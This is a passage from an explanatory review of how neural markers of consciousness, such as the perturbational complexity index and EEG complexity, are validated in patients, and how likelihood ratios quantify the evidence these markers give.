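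Dividing by H corrects for the amount of activity. A grid with few ones is easy to compress even if they are scattered at random, and its H is smaller (0.47 when a tenth of the digits are ones, and 1 when half are). The correction becomes unreliable when there is almost no response. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) therefore set PCI to zero when H was 0.08 or less. H is 0.08 when about 1% of the digits are ones, the share the researchers would expect from chance alone.

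Recordings from one healthy volunteer show the two ways PCI can be low. During wakefulness, a pulse set off changing activity in many areas, and PCI was 0.51. In deep non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response, and PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse produced a large slow wave across much of the cortex, but most areas responded in the same way, and PCI was only 0.23. A measure of how far activity spread would have indicated consciousness in this last case.

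### Testing the index

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI from 208 recordings of 52 people. The values for healthy people who were awake did not overlap with those for people in deep sleep or under deep anaesthesia.

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |
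| Recovered from the minimally conscious state (6 patients) | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious (6 patients) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and these two could communicate only by moving their eyes. Their high scores show that PCI doesn't depend on the ability to move. The gap between vegetative and minimally conscious patients was much smaller, with the highest vegetative score at 0.31 and the lowest minimally conscious score at 0.32. With six patients in each group, a gap that small could easily have arisen by chance.

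Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) ran a larger test in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first assembled a benchmark of 150 healthy people and brain-injured people who could communicate, and relied on their reports of whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive but often having vivid dreams. The unconscious conditions were non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. A complexity cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

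Including people who were dreaming or on ketamine makes this a demanding test, because a marker that merely tracked responsiveness or the presence of an anaesthetic would have misclassified them. But the researchers chose the cutoff to fit the same benchmark, which makes a perfect result easier to achieve. Even if all 150 people had contributed an unconscious recording, zero errors would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 2%. The actual limit is higher because many contributed only conscious recordings.

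People may also have forgotten experiences they had while asleep or anaesthetised. If so, some low scores came from conscious people, and a low PCI would be a less reliable sign of unconsciousness. Forgetting wouldn't weaken the evidence that a high PCI indicates consciousness, because that evidence depends on unconscious people not having high scores.

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to patients who could not communicate. Sinitsyn and colleagues later applied it to other patients in Moscow, and the people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Casarotto and Comanducci co-authored the second study, so it was not fully independent.

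| | Casarotto and colleagues | Sinitsyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious patients above the cutoff | 36 of 38 | 11 of 12 |
| Vegetative patients above the cutoff | 9 of 43 | 4 of 11 |

The index therefore detected about 19 out of 20 minimally conscious patients in one study and 11 out of 12 in the other, whereas the global effect in the tone test misses about six out of seven. PCI can also be high when the resting EEG looks poor. *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, by Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, describes minimally conscious patients who had mostly delta waves and very little alpha, but whose PCI still indicated a capacity for consciousness.

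Some misses may have technical causes. A pulse over damaged cortex can produce little or no response, so experimenters stimulate several sites and keep the highest score. In Moscow, experimenters could stimulate only one site in half of the patients, so they may have underestimated some scores.

### Vegetative patients with high scores

Across the two studies, 13 of 54 vegetative patients, about a quarter, scored above the PCI cutoff. The recordings are consistent with these being false positives, but also with the patients being conscious and unable to show it, in which case PCI detected consciousness that doctors had missed.

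Casarotto and colleagues favour the second reading, that these patients may retain a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not express. The benchmark results support this, since an index with no false positives among sleeping and anaesthetised people would not be expected to have so many among patients. The proportion is also plausible. In the larger study it was 9 of 43, or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%), which is consistent with the estimate that about 15% of patients with a vegetative diagnosis are covertly conscious. But similar proportions don't show that the two methods pick out the same patients.

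However, the benchmark's unconscious cases came from sleep and anaesthesia, which change many things in the brain at once. Suppose that consciousness requires both complex interactions within the cortex and some other mechanism. Sleep and anaesthesia might abolish both, and PCI would then separate conscious from unconscious people perfectly. But a brain injury might destroy the other mechanism and spare the complex interactions, leaving an unconscious patient with a high PCI, and testing more sleeping or anaesthetised people would not reveal this error.

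The word "capacity" also weakens the claim, because a cortex that could support consciousness may not be doing so during the recording. If the index measures only capacity, a high score in an unconscious patient doesn't refute the claim, but a doctor also can't conclude from the score that the patient is having an experience.

Follow-up hasn't settled the matter. Sinitsyn's team had six-month outcomes for three of their four high-scoring vegetative patients. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. The patient who improved had the most normal resting EEG of the group, which by itself could have raised doubts about the diagnosis. At the time of the recording, the high scorers did no better than the low scorers on the bedside scale.

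A more direct check would be to give high scorers the tennis-imagery task. Casali and colleagues recommended in 2013 testing PCI in patients who respond to such instructions. High scores in those patients would support the index, but they would not show that the other high scorers are conscious. *Consciousness science* describes a test that could determine which patients are conscious as a future goal for the field, so there is still no accepted standard for checking PCI in the patients for whom it would be most useful.

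### Complexity without a magnetic pulse

PCI requires a TMS machine, a compatible EEG amplifier and usually a brain scan to aim the coil. In Moscow, each recording session took two and a half to three hours. A variant called PCIst takes much less time to compute and, according to *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, performs about as well, but it still requires TMS. Other researchers have therefore looked for complexity in spontaneous brain activity.

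Random noise is also hard to compress, so an EEG contaminated by muscle activity could score as highly as a richly organised one. PCI largely avoids this problem because averaging over many pulses and testing for significance remove activity that the pulse did not cause.

Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, compared four measures of spontaneous EEG with PCI. Their data came from 15 volunteers, recorded awake and then under xenon, propofol or ketamine, with five people in each group. All 15 were unresponsive under the drug, but only those who had received ketamine reported experiences afterwards. The results for the three most informative measures were:

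- *Fluidity* is the extent to which patterns of connectivity between electrodes change and recur over time. It separated the recordings with conscious experience from those without as well as PCI did, with no errors.
- *Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resting signal* was lower under propofol than in wakefulness in all five volunteers. It did not clearly separate the two states in two of the five who received xenon, and it was higher under ketamine than in wakefulness in two others.
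- *Functional repertoire*, the number of different activity patterns, was smaller under anaesthesia in all 15 volunteers, including those who dreamed under ketamine.

The repertoire also fell in the ketamine group, who were having vivid dreams, so it tracks the drug or disconnection from the world, not the loss of consciousness. Without that group, it would have looked like a perfect marker. Fluidity passed the ketamine comparison, but only ten people provided unconscious recordings, and with no errors in ten cases, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

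Sarasso and colleagues make the broadest case for complexity, reviewing 182 human studies that used EEG, brain scans or magnetic pulses to measure complexity or related properties. Every study that compared consciousness with its absence supported a link between complexity and consciousness, despite differences in method and theory. This agreement is hard to dismiss, although several of the reviewers had helped to develop PCI, and studies with unclear results are less likely to be published. The review also left out animal-only studies, so its conclusion does not cover experiments like the one by Pal and colleagues.

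In those rats, the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the spontaneous EEG rose as slow waves declined, even when the animals did not wake. The increase was similar in the rats that carbachol woke. The researchers divided each score by the average score of scrambled signals with the same mix of frequencies, so a shift from slow to fast rhythms alone can't easily explain the result. This is the clearest case of high complexity without wakefulness, though in these animals the measure captured only changes over time at two recording sites.

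*Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) fitted mathematical models to recordings from the surface of the brain and found that the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which indicates how quickly two almost identical states of a system move apart, was also higher under anaesthesia than before or after. This doesn't contradict the findings with PCI, because an unstable system need not produce a varied, coordinated response to a pulse. But it does mean that "complexity" is too vague a name for a marker unless researchers specify the calculation.

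Researchers also didn't know as of 2025 how the sedative dexmedetomidine affects the complexity of responses to TMS, which PCI measures, according to *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a plan for a trial in healthy volunteers.

The strongest remaining test would measure PCI in animals like Pal's. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* notes that researchers can do this by stimulating the cortex through electrodes. If PCI stayed low in the rats that did not wake, it would have an advantage over complexity measured at rest. If it rose, researchers would face the same choice as with the high-scoring vegetative patients.

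## What a marker can show when no single one is sufficient

Almost every marker described so far has appeared at least once in someone who was, or may have been, unconscious or unaware of the stimulus. One clear case refutes the claim that a marker is sufficient, but it doesn't show how useful the marker is. A marker that appears in one unconscious patient in a thousand is insufficient, and so is one that appears in half of them. Doctors and experimenters need to know how much a marker should change their estimate of how likely someone is to be conscious.

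### Markers as strength of evidence

Bayes' theorem answers this in terms of odds. The odds that someone is conscious are the probability that they are, divided by the probability that they are not. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 to odds of 4. When the marker is present:

posterior odds = prior odds × (hit rate / false-positive rate)

The prior odds are the odds of consciousness before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The hit rate is how often the marker appears in conscious cases, and the false-positive rate is how often it appears in unconscious ones. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. A sufficient marker has a false-positive rate of zero, so its likelihood ratio is infinite and the prior odds no longer matter.

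As an invented example, suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely to be conscious as not, and the marker has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. The ratio of the two rates is 4, so finding the marker raises the probability that the patient is conscious from 0.5 to 0.80. If the false-positive rate is 0.4, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 0.67. The result also depends on the prior probability. If the prior is 0.1, a ratio of 4 raises the probability only to 0.31.

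When the marker is absent, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-positive rate). With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, this is 0.25, and a 0.5 probability of consciousness falls to 0.20. The absence of a marker with a low hit rate lowers the probability much less. The global effect in the tone test has an estimated hit rate of 0.14 in minimally conscious patients. Even if it never occurred in an unconscious patient, its absence would lower a probability of 0.5 only to 0.46.

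### Several markers at once

If a second marker also has a ratio of 4, the two ratios can be multiplied only if the markers are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the probability of having the other, both among conscious people and among unconscious people. The combined ratio is then 16, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.94. If the two markers always occur together, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.80.

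Real pairs of markers probably fall in between. Suppose 90% of conscious people who have the first marker also have the second, as do 60% of unconscious people who have the first. The second marker then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the combined ratio to 6 and the probability of consciousness to 0.86.

Workspace theorists regard the P3b, late gamma activity and long-distance synchrony as traces of one event, ignition. If they are right, finding all three in a patient is not much better evidence of consciousness than finding one. Markers that fail for different reasons give stronger evidence when combined. For example, deafness can abolish the brain's response to tones but doesn't stop a magnetic pulse from exciting the cortex.

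Testing more markers also raises the chance of a false positive. If a doctor tested 28 independent markers, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, about 76% of unconscious patients would test positive on at least one. Doctors therefore have to decide how to combine the markers before they test patients.

### Markers measured in the same patients

A hit rate from one study and a false-positive rate from another don't make a meaningful ratio, because the patients, diagnoses and cutoffs differ. Sitt, King and colleagues (2014), in *Large scale screening of neural signatures of consciousness*, avoided this problem by computing many EEG measures from the same recordings, taken while patients listened to the local-global tones. Neurologists assessed each patient on a standard bedside scale just before the recording. There were 75 recordings from vegetative patients, 68 from minimally conscious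 patients and 24 from brain-injured patients who were conscious.

None of the seven responses evoked by the sounds, including the mismatch negativity and the P3b, separated vegetative from minimally conscious patients, although the mismatch negativity separated both groups from conscious patients. Measures of the ongoing EEG did better. Six of ten measures of the strength of its rhythms distinguished vegetative from minimally conscious patients, with vegetative patients showing more delta activity and less theta and alpha. Their EEG was also less complex, and signals from distant electrodes shared less information.

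Sitt's team ran a separate test at each electrode without correcting for the number of tests. This makes chance differences easier to find, so an overly strict analysis is unlikely to explain why the sound responses failed. The team also had no obvious reason to want this result, since it included Dehaene and Naccache, in whose theory the P3b is central. But the P3b did better when a classifier combined many electrodes. The position of the wave varies between injured brains, so testing one electrode at a time can miss it.

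In *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness*, Engemann, Raimondo and colleagues (2018) tested whether a combination of markers works outside the hospital where it was developed. They started with nearly the same Paris recordings and added new ones from Paris and others from Liège, for a total of 327. They then trained a classifier made of many decision trees to distinguish minimally conscious from vegetative patients using up to 28 markers.

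The program's area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.77 on patients outside its training data. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen minimally conscious patient scores higher than a randomly chosen vegetative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The program did about as well (0.78) when trained on Paris patients listening to tones and tested on Liège patients at rest. Single markers also worked on new patients, but the combination always did better.

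An AUC covers every possible cutoff, so it doesn't correspond to one likelihood ratio. We can estimate the ratio at a particular cutoff by assuming that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUC of 0.77 then means the group averages are 1.04 standard deviations apart. The table applies three cutoffs to these assumed distributions, starting from a probability of 0.5.

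| Cutoff | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Ratio if the score is above it | Probability if above | Probability if below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Strict | 0.27 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

A strict cutoff makes a high score fairly convincing but a low score nearly uninformative. A lenient cutoff does the reverse, and there is no cutoff that makes both informative. In either case, the result gives the probability that a patient has a diagnosis of minimal consciousness, which is not quite the same as being conscious.

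The mix of patients also changes the result. In the first Paris group, 47% of recordings came from minimally conscious patients, compared with 73% in Liège. With a likelihood ratio of 2.3, a recording with a high score would have a 0.67 probability of coming from a minimally conscious patient in Paris and a 0.86 probability in Liège.

### Demanding a larger or longer signal

Defenders of a marker often reply to a counterexample by redefining it to count only large or lasting signals. This stricter cutoff lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lowers the hit rate, so by the odds formula the marker improves only if the false-positive rate falls by a larger proportion.

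A stricter cutoff for the P3b helps little, because the wave for unseen red lines in the 2014 masking experiment was about three quarters as large as the wave for lines that people saw but didn't need. Duration also did not reliably separate seen from unseen stimuli in the MEG experiments.

The P3b's hit rate also varies, from high for stimuli that people are looking for to close to zero for those they see but ignore. Biyu He (2023), in *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*, argues that this kind of variation is general and that a search for generic neural correlates may not be fruitful. Even within vision, the stimulus and the observer's state affect where and when activity related to awareness occurs and in which direction information flows. If He is right, a marker's likelihood ratio applies only to the situation in which it was measured, and researchers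 would have to measure it again for each new one.

### Stronger signals for seen stimuli

Many experiments make a stimulus invisible by weakening it, so a marker that only tracks how much information reaches the brain will look like a marker of awareness. Suppose a signal appears on 80% of trials with strong sensory evidence and 20% of trials with weak evidence, whatever the person experiences. If all the seen stimuli are strong and all the unseen ones weak, the signal is four times as common for seen stimuli, a ratio of 4. If seen and unseen stimuli are equally strong, the ratio is 1, and the signal doesn't distinguish them.

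Thorat and Chopra's (2026) review, *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, centers on whether awareness of a piece of information changes how the brain uses it in a given process. They include only experiments designed to limit differences in the information available between conditions, for example by matching performance. If people identify a shape equally well in two conditions but report seeing it more often in one, a difference in the process is harder to attribute to a weaker signal.

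By this standard, they find that awareness is most clearly linked to the control of attention. The evidence linking awareness to judging one's own accuracy is narrower. People can match simple features to locations, and retrieve the match, without awareness. These are functions, not brain signals, but they can guide the search for markers, because a marker of processing that survives without awareness will have a high false-positive rate.

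Matching is not a complete solution. Thorat and Chopra point out that identical pictures need not produce equal evidence in the brain, which complicates every study that sorts near-threshold trials into seen and unseen. Even when evidence does not directly explain a difference, stronger evidence may engage a control process at the same point that awareness appears, so the two would occur together without sharing a mechanism.

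The confound can also hide false positives, making a marker look better than it is. If unseen stimuli are always weak, the absence of a signal doesn't show whether a strong unseen stimulus would evoke one. The attentional blink leaves the stimulus strong, so it is a stricter test of a marker than masking is.

Another proposal is to use only stimuli that people plainly see, keep the experience constant, and vary the task, the report or attention. A signal that changes under these conditions can't be what makes the experience conscious. The method relies on people's reports only where nobody doubts them. But it can identify only signals that are unnecessary for an experience, and it doesn't provide a false-positive rate.

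### No agreed standard of unconsciousness

To measure a false-positive rate, researchers need a group of people they know to be unconscious. For patients, the usual standard is a bedside examination, and Engemann and colleagues note that misdiagnosis may exceed 40% when doctors rely on judgement without a standard scale. If some patients in the "unconscious" group are conscious, the measured rate mixes two groups:

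measured rate = (1 − m) × true false-positive rate + m × hit rate

If a marker has a hit rate of 0.8 and an actual false-positive rate of 0.1, but 15% of the group used to measure false positives is in fact conscious, the measured false-positive rate will be 0.205. The ratio of hits to false positives will then appear to be about 4 when it is actually 8.

Engemann's team found that the program's performance in Liège stayed stable even when they flipped up to 20% of the diagnoses at random. This suggests that the program can tolerate random labeling mistakes, but real diagnostic errors are not random. Covertly conscious patients are all diagnosed as vegetative, and the conscious patients whom doctors miss may well have unusual EEGs.

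The AUC gives a rough check on how many of the program's errors come from wrong diagnoses. Suppose that every minimally conscious patient is conscious, and that a perfect marker scores every conscious patient above every unconscious one but ranks conscious patients in random order. If a fraction m of the patients diagnosed as vegetative were conscious, the marker's AUC would be 1 − m/2. An AUC of 0.77 would then require 46% of them to be conscious. That seems too many, because doctors had examined these patients at least three times on different days with a standard scale. Most of the errors therefore probably come from the program rather than the diagnoses.

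Mistakes in the standard can also make a marker look more accurate than it is. A conscious patient who can't understand speech may fail both the bedside examination and a marker test that uses words. Researchers would then count the patient as unconscious and the marker's absence as correct, although both tests were wrong for the same reason.

One design can measure a test's false positives without establishing who is conscious. It applies to tests that look for EEG changes when a doctor asks an unresponsive patient to imagine a movement. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* reran published analyses of this kind on recordings made when nobody had given the study's commands, so any "response" was an error, even if the patient was fully awake. The researchers developed their procedure on 974 patients, fixed every rule, and then drew 730 new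 patients from the same collection. They also measured detection in healthy people who were imagining movements or counting sounds. The approach works only for markers that depend on an instruction, which excludes measures of resting complexity.

Markers of conscious content are hard to evaluate partly because researchers disagree about what counts as experience. If a triangle shown during the attentional blink evokes a marker but the participant cannot report the triangle, the signal is a hit if the participant briefly experienced it and a false positive if experience requires access. Researchers who disagree on this point could calculate different hit and false-positive rates from the same recordings.

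### Gaps in waking experience

The hit rate has a similar problem, because researchers usually assume that anyone awake is conscious of something. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, a brain-imaging study of advanced meditators, questions that assumption. It cites reports of meditative states in which perception becomes inaccessible briefly or, rarely, for long periods. People can describe such a state only afterwards, so they may have had an experience and forgotten it.

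Mind blanking, when an awake person's mind seems to be empty, is more common. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* reports that distant areas of the cortex shared less information during these moments, particularly in slow rhythms. The brain's response to outside stimuli was weaker from its early stages, and the usual late signs of conscious access were missing. The recordings would fit people having no experience, in which case the absence of the markers was accurate and it is wrong to assume that awake people are always conscious. They would also fit people having an experience they didn't notice, which the markers failed to detect.

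Michael Pitts, who with colleagues ran several of the P3b experiments described earlier, and the philosopher Francis Fallon take the doubt further in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026). They believe the field reached its present impasse by following a common intuition that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations. They compare experience to ragtime, with its offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

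The contrastive method relies on the intuition that consciousness is a continuous stream, which each stimulus either enters or doesn't. Experimenters sort trials into seen and unseen, then look for the moment when the brain responses diverge. If there is no continuous stream, some trials may have no correct label, and part of the disagreement about early and late markers may have no answer. But people reliably tell a clear picture from a blank screen, so the argument applies most to marginal trials, which provide most of the evidence on markers without awareness.

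### From clear cases to unclear ones

In 2024 Tim Bayne and colleagues proposed validating tests of consciousness in stages. Researchers would start with healthy adults, whose reports give the best available evidence, and keep the tests that agree with those reports and with one another. They would then apply those tests to groups whose consciousness is slightly less certain, revise them, and repeat the process with still less certain groups. The approach resembles the history of temperature measurement, in which scientists improved their thermometers and their understanding of heat together without a perfect standard for either.

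The perturbational complexity index has already gone through part of this process, from waking and sleeping volunteers to people dreaming under ketamine and then to patients. Each step relies on an assumption that it can't test. The step to patients assumes that when a brain injury abolishes consciousness, it also lowers complexity.

Researchers can choose intermediate groups that test a marker as severely as possible. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* did this with two rare genetic disorders. Children with Angelman syndrome have sleep-like slow waves when awake, and children with a duplication on chromosome 15 (Dup15q syndrome) have wake-like rhythms in non-REM sleep. A marker that only tracks these rhythms should fail in one group or the other. The researchers trained classifiers to tell waking from sleep in the children with Angelman syndrome, using either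 the strength of the rhythms or the unpredictability (entropy) of the signal. When they tested the classifiers on typical children and on children with Dup15q, those that used entropy did better than those that used rhythm strength.

This is a harder test than comparing typical waking with typical sleep. But it still treats non-REM sleep as unconscious, and people often report an experience when woken from it, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise wakefulness rather than consciousness.

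### Changing the brain directly

Experimenters can't distinguish the mechanism of an experience from its by-products by recording brain activity alone. They have to change the activity and see whether the experience changes. Magnetic stimulation can change activity near the surface of the brain, but it affects a fairly wide area and doesn't reach deep structures precisely. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) recommends ultrasound, which can reach both surface and deep areas.

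A device outside the head sends pressure waves through the skull so that they converge on one point, where the vibration alters the activity of neurons. The wavelength limits how small that point can be. At 500 kilohertz, with sound travelling at about 1,500 metres per second, the wavelength is about 3 millimetres. Higher frequencies would give a finer focus, but the skull absorbs more of them.

The ultrasound focus may stretch for tens of millimetres along the beam, and the skull can distort and shift it. This may explain why people saw a diffuse light rather than a small spot when researchers applied ultrasound to their visual cortex. Experimenters can correct for some of the distortion with a CT scan of the skull and an array of many small sources.

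The informative experiment for a marker of content would be to produce the signal artificially. If ultrasound evoked the activity behind a marker in an alert volunteer who then reported no change in experience, that activity would not be sufficient for access. If the stimulation evoked a specific experience every time, the case for the mechanism would be much stronger. Freeman and colleagues want to use ultrasound to study the disputed role of the prefrontal cortex, among other questions.

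Nobody has settled how ultrasound acts on neurons, and researchers can't yet predict reliably whether given settings will excite an area or suppress it. The effects can also outlast the stimulation, which makes it hard to mix stimulated and unstimulated trials in one session. In one primate study, 40 seconds of ultrasound changed the brain's connections for more than an hour. Volunteers would also still have to report what they experienced. If prefrontal stimulation reduced "seen" answers, experimenters would need enough catch trials to find out whether it had changed sensitivity or the response criterion.

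### Patients, infants, other animals and machines

*From detection to decision* (2026) places tasks that require a patient to follow instructions among the strongest evidence of preserved thought in people who can't respond. An unconscious patient's brain would be unlikely to produce the activity pattern for imagining tennis each time a doctor asked for it. But many conscious patients can't do the task, so failing it is only weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

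Passive measures require less of the patient but have weaker ratios, which is a reason to use several. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* notes that the American and European academies of neurology both recommend combining methods when repeated bedside examinations are ambiguous. Boly (2026) writes in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* that the perturbational complexity index is also moving towards clinical use.

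How probable consciousness must be depends on the decision. A 30% chance that a patient can feel pain is a good reason to give pain relief but a poor basis for telling a family that the patient is aware of them. The hardest cases are patients whose brains are inactive except for an isolated patch of working cortex. None of the groups used to validate the markers resembles these patients, so the likelihood ratios for their results are unknown.

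Infants cannot report what they experience. A wave resembling the P300 appears between 6 and 16 months of age, but it is weaker, later and more variable than in adults. Neither its appearance at 6 months nor its absence in a newborn shows when experience begins, because conscious adults often fail to produce a P3b and comatose patients sometimes produce something like one. An immature brain might also produce the same experience with a different signal.

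Macaques are an easier case, because their brains resemble ours and trained animals can indicate that they did not see a stimulus. Birds, fish, octopuses and insects may have no equivalent of the signals used as markers in humans. A bee has close to a million neurons and can learn which coloured branch of a maze to take, but neither fact shows whether it is conscious. The human cerebellum has four times as many neurons as the cortex and seems to contribute nothing to experience, and people do some complex things unconsciously.

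None of these brain signals exists in a computer, and a likelihood ratio measured in people does not carry over to a machine. Thorat and Chopra argue that before extending any test to other systems, we would need to show that it predicts consciousness in humans, and then have a reason to think that the relevant organisation stays the same. Experts disagree about whether such a reason is possible. Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, objects that their argument defines intelligence so broadly that it includes every capacity cognitive science can measure. On that definition, no test of what a machine can do would count as evidence of consciousness, even if the same test worked well in people.
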